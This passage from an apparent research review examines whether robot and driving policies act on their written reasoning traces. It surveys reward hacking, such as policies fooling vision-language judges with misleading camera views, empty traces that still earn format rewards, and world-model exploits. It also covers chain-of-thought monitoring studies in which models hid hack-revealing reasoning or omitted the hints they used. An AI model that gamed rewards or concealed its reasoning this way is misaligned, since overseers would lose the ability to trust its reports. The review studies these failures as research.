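The large share without movement could arise even if the robot followed every trace. One trace is an instruction to pick up the cream cheese and move it above the bowl, which takes several chunks because the arm first has to reach the cream cheese. To move one object, the gripper has to close once and open once. In a 300-step attempt with 30 chunks, about 24 traces would include an intent to grasp or release. If each gripper movement fits within one chunk, a robot that followed every trace would match only 2 of the 24, or 8%. In an attempt half as long, it would match 2 of 12, or 17%. A matching rate of 9.0% is therefore not alarming in itself.

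When the gripper did move, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time. After a stated intent to release, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened only 8.7%.

Some of these opposite movements may also be consistent with the trace. A trace for picking up a bowl and releasing it on a plate contains the word "release", but the gripper has to close first. The robot may also need to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp before it can try again. Karnik and colleagues looked only at the next chunk, and checking a few chunks further would help separate movements the robot postponed from those it ignored.

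In other cases where the gripper moved opposite to the trace, the policy probably did bypass its reasoning. DeepThinkVLA's traces were often wrong about whether the gripper was holding something. For example, a trace might state that the gripper is holding a moka pot and should release it when the gripper is empty and positioned around the pot. If the gripper then closes, the policy has followed the image instead of the text. This would fit the earlier finding that reversing such claims had no detectable effect on success.

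When Karnik and colleagues steered the traces toward more accurate text, movements in the stated direction rose from 9.0% to 14.0% and opposite movements fell from 14.9% to 10.4%. But the gripper moved about as often as before, and the success rate did not improve. Agreement may have risen because the text better described what the arm was going to do anyway, not because the arm followed the text more closely.

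### Agreement without use, and use without agreement

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement between traces and actions in the same driving models whose traces they edited. They labeled both the stated intent and the speed command as accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing down, and allowed more than one label where the meaning was ambiguous. They counted a trace as agreeing with the action if the two shared at least one label.

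ORION's traces agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. They agreed because the text and the path both responded to the same camera images, not because the path followed the meaning of the text. The traces also mentioned objects that weren't there in 50% to 72% of cases with a pedestrian standing or walking in the car's lane.

Alpamayo 1.5's path did respond to the meaning of its text, but agreement between the two was sometimes very low. It was only 13% at 10 to 20 meters from a stopped car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such low scores to timing. The model began braking early and was soon crawling, while its traces still contained instructions to slow down. Comparing the text and path at a single moment counts this as a contradiction, even if earlier instructions to slow down had caused the braking.

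The formal definition of faithfulness that Mayumu and colleagues propose also runs into trouble here. They hold that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the trace, T the path and X the input. In words, once the scene is known, the trace should give no further information about the path. Recall the two policies that had to fetch a mug and wrote "mug" in 75% of attempts and "can" in the rest. For the policy that ignores its text, this quantity is zero, so it would pass as faithful. For the policy whose hand always goes to the object it has named, the quantity is 0.81 bits, so it would fail. The condition therefore favors the policy that ignores its reasoning.

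Reversing this idea gives researchers a way to detect whether a policy uses its text without editing any of it. A researcher could run the policy many times on the same scene with different random seeds. The image and instruction would stay the same and the traces would differ only by chance, so if the movements varied systematically with the traces, the text must have influenced them. In the mug example, the text-following policy's hand would match its text every time, while the text-ignoring policy's hand would match 62.5% of the time by coincidence.

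Comparisons across different inputs can't establish that the reasoning trace affects the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite work by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo R1's sensor inputs and found that its path shifted 5.3 times as much when the trace changed as when it did not. A stronger disturbance could have changed the trace and the path independently. The 88 scenes in which R1 gave different explanations for the same input would allow a better test, but three runs per scene are too few to show whether the trace affects the path.

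## When the success signal itself is wrong

A reward can count a failed attempt as a success. Training then reinforces every token of that attempt, including the movements. A policy that learns to produce such false successes is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This problem is separate from that of a robot that completes its task while writing a trace that had no influence on its movements, where the reward is correct and only the trace is faulty.

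A false success can come with an accurate trace or a misleading one. Suppose a robot told to lift a can learns to hold its gripper in front of the camera, so that the can seems to have left the table. Its trace could describe blocking the camera or contain the usual sentence about lifting the can.

False successes do the most harm when true ones are rare. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail and the signal is accurate, the policy learns nothing from them. If the signal wrongly marks one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Suppose a detector marks every true success as a success, but also 10% of failures. When the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures, compared with about one in 200 when it succeeds in 95%.

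### Rules in a simulator

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can check whether the can is next to the pot. Such a check is rarely wrong about where objects are, but it may leave out something the designer cared about. If the program requires the bowl to be on the plate for only an instant, a bowl that slides across the plate and onto the floor counts as a success.

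When Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus, they required the goal state to hold for at least ten time steps in a row, the length of one of the policy's action chunks, so brief contact no longer counted as success. They used this rule only for testing, but it would also work in a training reward. A bowl that balances on the rim of the plate for ten steps and then falls would still count as a success.

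*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes a less clear case. It applied GRPO with a success reward to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that writes no traces. One simulated task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration the robot grasped the can, lifted it and put it down, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can across the table. It also learned to push in tasks that required placing one object beside another. The paper calls this "pushcut" (push-driven shortcut) and explains that grasping and pushing earn the same reward if the object ends up in the right place.

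Success at moving the can rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, although *SimpleVLA-RL* doesn't report how much of the gain came from pushing. Pushing meets the stated goal, since the can ends up next to the pot. *SimpleVLA-RL* presents pushcut as a useful discovery, comparable to new reasoning patterns that language models develop in training. Whether pushcut is a hack depends on what the designer wanted. Pushing a sealed can is harmless, but pushing an open one might spill it, and the success rule doesn't distinguish between them.

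Pushcut would be a good test for a policy that writes traces. DeepThinkVLA trained on the same can task, and its imitation data would have taught it to write about picking up the can. If it too began to push the can, the reward would have reinforced writing about picking it up along with the pushing. The KL penalty, which *SimpleVLA-RL* removed, might make such a change of strategy less likely.

A correct rule can also reward movements that work only in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that controllers optimized in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the policy trained with reinforcement learning placed an empty cup correctly in 94.2% of simulated attempts but only 10% of attempts on physical arms. Most of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, when the figures were 77.3% and 2%. Ordinary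 differences in cameras, backgrounds and calibration could explain it, so the results don't show that the policy exploited the simulator.

### Models that judge success from images

For physical robots, developers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge from video whether an attempt succeeded. The policy can then earn reward by producing images that the model mistakes for success.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on a simulated task of picking up a nut and fitting it in place. The reward from the judge rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs. The judge often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

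Their remedy is to improve the judge's instructions before training begins. They cut three to ten demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, with a label for whether the task was complete by then. A second model rewrites the instructions up to 100 times, keeping each version that raises the score

score = (share of failures recognized) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognized)

Gumbsch and colleagues keep the weight small because they consider false successes much worse than missed ones. The small weight also creates a loophole in the search, because instructions that make the judge answer "failure" every time score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. They therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. With the improved instructions, policies learned better than with other vision-language judges across a range of simulated tasks, and a physical arm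 learned to put a lid on a pot.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested judges on a larger scale. They trained policies on 40 tasks, almost all simulated, starting from random movements and using only a judge's estimate of progress as the reward. Policies reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks when GPT-5 was the judge, and on 24 when the judge was SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained for the purpose.

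Most of the failures with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models were reward hacking, in which the judge reported high progress while true success stayed near zero. The judges mistook hidden objects for lifted ones, or a gripper near an object for one holding it, and the policies learned to create those views. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and identified the main cause of each failure. The main cause was the judge reporting a success that hadn't happened in 42% of failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, 35% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 9% with SOLE-R1. With so few attempts spread over several judges, the first three figures are indistinguishable, but SOLE-R1's is much lower.

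SOLE-R1 failed in a different way, by sometimes giving rewards that were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from, though it usually detected when the robot had not succeeded. This error is safer because the policy fails to learn the task rather than learning the wrong behavior.

SOLE-R1 writes out its reasoning before each estimate, and Schroeder and colleagues tested whether this protects it from hacking. A version trained without reasoning gave less informative rewards, but its additional failures came mainly from weak signal rather than hacking. Resistance to hacking depended more on the training videos. A version trained only on near-expert attempts, some of them partly reversed, was much easier to exploit than one also trained on videos of robots making real mistakes.

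That result suggests a limit to Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy. Their clips all come from demonstrations and include many unfinished attempts, but few of the odd situations that a learning policy creates, such as a gripper parked in front of the camera. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit errors in SOLE-R1 and that physical robots need separate safety measures.

### Practice inside a learned world model

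A learned world model is a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given movement. A policy can practice inside it by choosing an action chunk, receiving the predicted images and choosing the next chunk. Another network judges success from the predicted images. This saves wear on real robots, but the policy can exploit errors in the predictions, the success judgments or both.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp from movements that fail on the real robot. The errors build up because the model bases each prediction on its own earlier ones. They also grow as the policy improves, because the policy starts to make movements missing from the model's training data. During training, the policy's success rate inside the model could keep rising while its real success rate lagged behind.

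Their reward comes from a small classifier that estimates the probability of success from one predicted image and gives the reward if that probability is at least 0.5. A single wrong image can therefore end an attempt and count it as a success. Requiring the goal to hold for ten steps, as Karnik and colleagues did, would probably remove some of these errors, but not those in which the model keeps predicting images of an object in a hand that never held it.

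Jiang and colleagues instead tried to keep the predictions accurate. They started some practice attempts shortly before the moments where the policy tended to fail, so that fewer errors could build up. Partway through training, they also collected new attempts from the improved policy and updated the world model with them. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. On two LIBERO suites, adding 1,000 attempts by the original policy to its first 1,500 raised final success from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The full method also raised average success on physical robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another.

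Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward when its predictions look unreliable:

adjusted reward = (1 − α · H) · R

R is the reward from the judge. H is another network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how far the predicted images differ from what would really happen, and α sets the size of the penalty. Success averaged 63.7% on three LIBERO suites, compared with 60.9% for a simplified version of WoVR that never updated its world model. On a physical humanoid, success rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts, but that increase could easily be chance.

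GRPO can cancel the formula's penalty. Suppose α is 1 and only one attempt in eight seems to succeed, with an H of 0.8. The penalty cuts its reward from 1 to 0.2, but the other seven rewards are zero, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reduction, and the attempt gets an advantage of about +2.5 either way. The penalty works only if the group contains another apparent success to compare it with. If a second attempt also seems to succeed, with an H of 0.1, it gets +2.4 and the doubtful one gets only +0.2. The method is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where a lone false success is most likely.

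Several benchmarks from October 2026 confirm that world models are too optimistic. *WorldFailBench* (2026) used pairs of similar scenes, with a policy doing well in one and worse in the other. On the pairs from RoboTwin, the world models it tested understated the drop in 95.2% of their responses. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with true ones for four VLA policies. The line it fitted to existing models predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, because those models tended to show failed grasps as completed. Its own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall bias.

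Making a world model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding new failures to the training data reduced over-optimism by 12.4 points, but it lowered the model's ratings of successful actions as well as failing ones. A useful model has to widen the difference between those ratings. The paper's proposed repair did so, but using the repaired model to pick the best of several actions brought no clear benefit.

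*Rollback* (2026) reports a better result. Its reward model classified none of 40 replayed real-world failures as successes, though with so few attempts the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. More importantly, the test used old failures rather than attempts by a policy trained to fool the model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls for testing with such a policy, because a policy that trains inside a world model searches for the model's errors and can find ones that a fixed set of examples misses.

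### Format rewards and empty text

In DeepThinkVLA, the reward for correct format is the easiest to earn without doing anything useful. Yin and colleagues don't reward what the text means, so "Continue with the task", placed between the right markers, earns as much as an accurate description of the scene, and so does a trace that repeats the same sentence at every step.

Yu and colleagues saw one language model produce placeholder text. This is an extreme case, and the KL penalty makes it less likely in DeepThinkVLA. A stricter format rule would help only a little, because a model could satisfy a forty-word requirement with padding, or a requirement to name an object by naming any object.

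The robot may still turn on the stove when its reasoning trace is empty, and the success reward is then correct. But the policy also receives the format reward, which was meant to preserve the reasoning, without writing any.

### Whether the trace gives the hack away

Reading a policy's reasoning traces might reveal that it has learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The best evidence on this comes from language models, and the two best-known studies, both from 2025, support different conclusions.

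*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The model had found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as making the program exit before the tests ran, and it often stated this plan in its reasoning. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed a hack, the model learned to leave out such statements but continued to hack.

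In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints they used. Training with outcome rewards made this more common at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers also built six training environments in which hints pointed to wrong answers and the reward favored those answers. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

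The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Cheating on a programming test takes several steps, and a model that works them out in its reasoning leaves a record. But a model can choose the option a hint points to without working anything out. This fits the theoretical result that reasoning must appear in the text only when the model can't do the task without it.

Later work on models that take images shows another way a trace can mislead. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that received a high outcome reward for correctly answering a question about a chart, even though it invented the visual evidence for its answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish careful deduction from a guess with an invented explanation. These results suggest that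 the openness Baker and colleagues observed is specific to certain models and tasks and can't be relied on in general.

Another approach tests the reasoning instead of reading it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed TRACE, which cuts a model's reasoning short at several points, forces an answer each time and records how often that answer earns the reward. Suppose a model that solves the problem honestly earns the reward 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time after successive quarters of its reasoning, an average of 45%. A model that has found a shortcut might earn it 90% of the time at every point. The high average reveals the shortcut even if the written reasoning shows no sign of it. TRACE detected hacks more than 65% better in mathematics, and more than 30% better in programming, than the strongest model they tried that only read the reasoning. Yu and colleagues note that the calculation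 resembles the causal importance metric.

TRACE would work poorly on current robot policies. It assumes that an honest solution needs the reasoning, but DeepThinkVLA succeeds about as often on LIBERO with its reasoning masked. The method would therefore flag nearly every honest success. It might be more useful on tasks where the robot has to keep a written record, such as counting button presses.

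No published study appears to have tested whether a robot's reasoning trace reveals that it is exploiting its reward. The policies that fooled their judges in the experiments of Gumbsch and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues wrote no text, which shows that a robot can learn to exploit its reward through trial and error without forming a plan in words. A policy that does write traces could learn the same exploit through its action tokens alone.

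Its traces would also probably look normal. A policy like DeepThinkVLA learns to write from explanations of successful demonstrations, none of which describe blocking a camera, and the KL penalty discourages new kinds of sentences. A monitor could look for claims that don't match the scene, such as a can described as lifted while it stands on the table. But DeepThinkVLA often misstates what its gripper is holding even with no sign of hacking, so a false claim would be weak evidence of it. And if the monitor is itself a vision-language model, it may misread the camera view just as the judge did.

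Researchers could test this directly in simulation. They could train a trace-writing policy with a judge that has a known blind spot, and use the simulator's record of object positions to identify false successes. They could then see whether a reader who isn't told which successes were false can tell their traces from those of true successes.

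## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the outcome

A success reward does not depend on the meaning of the reasoning trace, so several groups have added a reward for the text. Some reward a trace for being true, and others reward it for matching the movement that follows. These rewards can make traces more accurate or more consistent with the movement, but they don't ensure that the policy uses the trace when it chooses its actions.

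### Grading the explanation

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward with three parts. In the first, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 compares the policy's trace with a reference trace for the same scene and grades it from 0 to 5. A trace gets a 5 if both the maneuver and its causes match the reference. The second part is the 0-or-1 score, described earlier, for agreement between text and path. The third covers the path, including its distance from the expert's path, any collision, and sudden changes in acceleration.

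NVIDIA chose this kind of grader because judging an explanation is often easier than writing one. It also kept a KL penalty, partly to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the grades. One drawback is that a policy that chooses a different but equally safe maneuver and explains it honestly would get a lower grade, because the reference explains what the recorded driver did.

Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning grade by 45%. Training rewarded measures like this grade and the consistency score, so the increase is weak evidence of a broader improvement. Reinforcement learning also works on a path that the network writes as tokens, but when the model drives, the action expert computes the path separately. Agreement between the reasoning and the token path may not fully carry over to the path the model drives.

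### A critic for five links

Checking that the path matches the stated maneuver doesn't test the rest of the trace. A policy could describe a pedestrian who isn't there, state that it will brake, and then brake, and it would pass the check. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained Pinocchio, a critic that checks the five links in their definition of a consistent trace. Their driving policy writes a scene description, a justification and a maneuver, followed by a path of 24 points covering six seconds.

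To train the critic, they collected 40,000 examples, a quarter from each of four sources:

- explanations that Google's Gemini model had written for expert driving;
- traces and paths from the policy after SFT;
- records in which they replaced one part, such as the justification, with the same part from another record;
- records in which Gemini had deliberately introduced one contradiction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled each link as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. Foutter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these labels.

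They also had four people label 100 of the traces. The table compares the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent links) on 250 new examples.

| Link | Gemini matches human majority | Kappa, Gemini and one person | Kappa, two people | Critic's balanced accuracy |
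|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 87% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 81% |
| Description to justification | 87% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 78% |
| Justification to maneuver | 95% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Maneuver to path | 88% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Justification to path | 88% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 90% |

On four of the links, Gemini agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with one another. The percentages in the first column are slightly too high because they leave out traces on which the four people split evenly, which were probably the hardest.

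The link from description to justification is the weakest, and its labels may not quite measure whether the justification follows from the description. The published instructions for Gemini were to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. A justification that contradicted the description but fit the image would therefore pass.

The reward for training the driving policy is

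r = −ADE + Σₑ log Pₑ + r_format

where Pₑ is the critic's probability that link e is consistent, and r_format is +1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise. The logarithm makes one bad link very costly. If the critic gives every link a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If it gives one link 0.05 instead, the sum falls to −3.42. The difference of 2.89 counts as much as 2.89 meters of average path error.

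### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. For comparison, they trained four other versions from the same SFT model. One had only the path error as its reward. Another was rewarded by a model judge that graded the output against the expert's reasoning and path, using the scoring instructions from *Alpamayo-R1*. The other two were rewarded based on how the trace affected the policy's confidence in its own path.

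Gemini judged the consistency of the results:

| Reward | ADE (m) | All five links | Image to description | Description to justification | Justification to maneuver | Maneuver to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Model judge | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
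| Trace predicts own path | 5.546 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 95.2% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Own trace against swapped traces | 4.196 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The path-error reward alone raised consistency by 15.7 percentage points, nearly half of the 33.7 points gained with Pinocchio, so outcome rewards don't always make the text and the movement less consistent. But most of this gain came from the two links that end at the path, which rose by 13.5 and 15.9 points, while the two that check the description and justification rose by about 4. The SFT model had learned to explain expert driving, so a path closer to the expert's would fit its explanations better even if the policy computed the path without using them.

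Pinocchio added another 18 points but increased ADE by 0.155 meters, or 3.7%. The model judge gave most of the same benefit and did better on the description and justification. Foutter and colleagues suggest that Pinocchio did worse on those two because they are the links it judges least accurately.

Pinocchio's lead of 3.9 points over the model judge is hard to interpret because Gemini both labeled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so training with Pinocchio indirectly optimized the policy for Gemini's judgments. The larger improvement over the path-error reward is more convincing, because the policy trained with the model judge also improved by 14 points, and that judge was not trained on Gemini's consistency labels. The ranking was the same on about 15,000 new scenes from the United States, with 64.8% for Pinocchio, 62.4% for the model judge and 47.4% for the path-error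 reward.

### Why rewarding predictive traces failed

One of the alternative rewards left the policy slightly less consistent than SFT alone, at 25.0%. Its formula is

r = tanh( 10 · [ log π(A | x, R) − log π(A | x) ] )

Here x is the input, R is the trace, and A is the path the policy itself predicted. A trace gets a high reward if it makes that path more probable.

This favors confidence over accuracy. A false trace can earn the full reward if it makes the policy more confident in a bad path. The tanh function also levels off quickly. The log-probability covers all 24 points of the path, and a total gain of only 0.3 earns 0.995 out of a maximum of 1. Many attempts may therefore have earned almost the same reward, which would have given GRPO little useful information. The formula does not include path error, which may be why the policy's ADE remained high.

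The other reward compares how probable the policy's path is after its own trace with how probable it is after traces that call for a different maneuver. This comes closer to rewarding use of the trace, because a policy that ignores its trace would gain nothing from this reward. Consistency was 43.9%, about the same as with path error alone, but consistency doesn't directly measure how much the path depends on the trace. Foutter and colleagues did not report editing the trained policies' traces to see whether the paths had come to depend on them more.

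### Sixty-six invented hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. To test this, they had Gemini add a hazard to the camera image in 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each policy's outputs for the original and edited images. It scored the response to the hazard in the text, the response in the path, and the overall fit among text, path and hazard, each from 0 to 2. Only a 2 counted as success.

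The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Policy | Text responds | Path responds | Text and path both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Model judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Path error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the overall success rate with Pinocchio, 7.6% against Alpamayo's 4.6%, as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five successful scenes against three. If two policies were equally good and had eight successes between them, a gap of at least this size would occur by chance about 70% of the time. The true success rate with Pinocchio could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. The test therefore can't show whether rewarding consistency improves responses to rare hazards.

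The difference in path responses, 21 against 16 for the path-error version, could also be due to chance. The gap with Alpamayo is larger, but that model has a different design and different training data. Foutter and colleagues advise treating the results only as an indication, because none of the policies had trained on AI-generated images.

The counts are also weak evidence that the image may sometimes change the path directly, bypassing the text. With Pinocchio, the path responded appropriately to the hazard in 21 scenes, but the text identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded appropriately without such text. Some of those traces may still have mentioned the hazard vaguely, which could also explain the response.

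### Checking the text against the simulator

A simulator can check some statements more reliably than another model's opinion can. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on five tasks, including a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban and a simulated robot arm that accepts commands such as "pick" with a set of coordinates. Before each action, the model describes the current state and predicts the next one. A language model compares both statements with the simulator's record, sometimes by extracting positions that a program can check.

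The reward for each turn's text is

r_text = 0.5 · (match with the current state) + 0.5 · (match with the next state)

This adds at most 1 point per turn to the rewards for format and task success. Wang and colleagues give the example of 10 points for success. At that value, ten turns of accurate text earn as much as completing the task.

The average score across the five tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and success at Sokoban from 0.61 to 0.79. The full method also calculated an advantage for each turn before assigning credit to individual tokens, so the reward for accurate text does not account for all of the gain. When the researchers tested the two changes separately, the reward for accurate text helped consistently, while the new credit method gave uneven results.

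Some agents learned to exploit the judge by writing generic statements that met its criteria without describing the particular situation. In Sokoban, for instance, "a box still has to reach its target" would be true on almost every turn. The problem was most evident with the more precise credit method, which helped the agents maximize the reward even where the reward was flawed. Wang and colleagues developed several ways to reduce this exploitation.

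Ko, Chen and colleagues, in *Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment*, check the text against what the action causes. Their method, VAORA, trains a vision-language model on physics puzzles. One reward compares the trace with the initial scene. The others compare its claims about placement and collisions with what the environment shows after the action:

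r = q · (1 + R_collision + R_placement)

q is another agent's estimate of the probability that the action will succeed. If both R terms run from 0 to 1, an action with a q of 0.8 earns 2.4 with a correct account and 0.8 with a wrong one, while an action with a q of 0.1 earns at most 0.3. Multiplying by q stops the model from collecting large rewards for accurately predicting its own failures. But a promising action with a wrong account can then earn more than a poor action with a correct one.

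Ko and colleagues report that the trained model generalized to new puzzles, another simulated environment and questions about physical events. VAORA could be useful for robots, because sensors can check whether a statement such as "the gripper will close on the can" comes true. Like VAGEN, though, it rewards the text for being right about the action, whether or not the text caused the action.

### Selecting traces that predict the expert's action

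Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, improve the training examples without a reward or critic. For each demonstration, they take several types of reasoning text, such as a plan, a list of visible objects, the next move and the gripper's position. They combine random subsets of these into traces and train one model in two roles. In the first role, it writes a trace and then an action, as a policy would. In the second, it receives the expert's action and writes a trace that could explain it.

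The model then proposes several traces for each demonstration, and each trace gets the weight

w(R) = p(R, A | x) / q(R | x, A)

where A is the expert's action, p is the model's probability in the first role and q its probability in the second. The method draws one trace at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose two traces differ only in how well they predict the expert's action, which has a probability of 0.6 after one and 0.2 after the other. The method then selects the first 75% of the time. Finally, a new policy learns from the selected traces by imitation.

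This resembles the reward that failed for Foutter and colleagues, but here a trace must predict the expert's action, so making the model confident in a mistake isn't rewarded. On LIBERO-90, success was 75.9% without reasoning, 78.6% with every type of text and 79.5% with selected traces, which were half as long. The method also removed irrelevant material. When Ganai and colleagues added subjective remarks about the weather to traces for walking and wheeled robots, only about 37% of the selected traces kept them.

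They ran each policy 117 times across nine tasks on a physical arm. The policy trained on selected traces succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 63% for one trained on every type of text and 53% for one trained without reasoning. In a driving test, selection reduced the collision rate from 0.38% to 0.30%.

In those 117 attempts, however, the policies acted without writing any text, so the gain came from what they had learned during training, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment with TacitVLA. Traces selected for predicting the action made better training material, but this doesn't show that a policy that writes such traces will follow them.

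The selected text may also explain less than it appears to. "Move left" predicts a leftward movement very well because it restates the movement, and the method favored short descriptions of the next move over longer explanations of why to make it. These descriptions could help a supervisor anticipate the arm's movements, but they give little insight into the policy's reasons.

### Satisfying the critic without using the trace

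The main objection to all these rewards is that a policy can learn to write better text and still bypass it. In the earlier example of a mug and a can, the text-ignoring policy reaches for the mug in 75% of attempts. If it writes "mug" with probability p, its text and movement agree with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A reward for agreement pushes p toward 1, which raises agreement from 62.5% at the original p of 0.75 to 75%. If the success reward also trains the robot to reach for the mug every time, agreement reaches 100%. The text is then correct and consistent with the movement, but the reward has only trained the robot to predict the movement in its text. Changing the word would still not change where the hand reaches.

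Checking more links for consistency doesn't prevent this, because a policy that sees the scene clearly can write a fully consistent trace and still compute the path directly from the image.

A model can also satisfy a critic by writing vague text. The study instructs Gemini to count a justification as consistent with the path if it makes no specific claim about the movement. "Proceed with care" would pass with almost any path, while "brake to a stop before the crossing" could fail. The link from justification to path improved by 28 points with Pinocchio, and some of that gain could have come from less specific wording. Counting the specific claims in traces before and after training would help to show whether it did.

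A reward for plausible text may also discourage honest text. If a policy brakes because the car ahead has slowed, but the reference explanation mentions a red light, a trace that names the true cause could earn less reward than one that names the light. OpenAI's experiment with a coding model, described in the previous section, showed a more serious version of this risk, because the model learned to hide revealing thoughts when they were penalized.

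One reply to the objection is that a reliable forecast is useful even if it didn't influence the movement. If "turn left" precedes a left turn in nearly every case, a supervisor has time to intervene. This is a good argument for monitoring ordinary driving, where consistency can be tested on many examples. It is weaker for rare situations, where the forecast may fail, and it doesn't help a supervisor who wants to change the movement by correcting the text.

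Another approach is to reward the policy when its actions depend on its reasoning. The comparison with swapped traces is meant to do this, as are Yu and colleagues' rewards for causal importance in language models. Both can also favor text that affects the output without making sense, so they would need a check on the text's meaning. A convincing test of the trained policy would then use edits to the reasoning that were not used in the reward.

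### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

Developers can also use the plan to choose the robot's movements when it acts, without changing its training. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a policy writes down the steps it has completed and the next one, then samples several possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence, a vision-language model compares the outcomes with the written next step, and the robot carries out the sequence whose outcome best matches that step.

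Wu and colleagues designed their method, SEAL, for policies that plan well but act unreliably. On familiar tasks, one of their trained policies always planned correctly, and most failures came from its movements. For example, a policy might write that it will pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead. They report that SEAL improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned behaviors in new ways.

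The selection step lets the text affect what the robot does, even if the policy ignores the text when generating movements. Suppose one in ten sampled sequences picks up the soup and the rest pick up the cream cheese. If the plan is to pick up the soup, a single sample follows it 10% of the time, but at least one of ten independent samples follows it about 65% of the time, and an accurate selector will choose that one. If someone changes the plan to the cream cheese, the selector will choose a sequence that picks up the cream cheese instead.

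The selector can't choose the right movement if none of the sampled movements would pick up the soup, and if the plan names the wrong object, the selector will choose a movement that follows the mistaken plan. It may also misjudge an outcome, as happened with the judges that policies learned to fool. Wu and colleagues could run candidate movements in copies of the simulated scene, but a physical robot would need a model that predicts the results accurately and quickly enough to act on them.

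SEAL also closes only part of the bypass. The written step may determine which object the robot picks up, but SEAL does not test what led the policy to choose that step.

### Reasoning without readable text

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling a robot arm. A sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf" covers many action chunks and gives little guidance about the next one.

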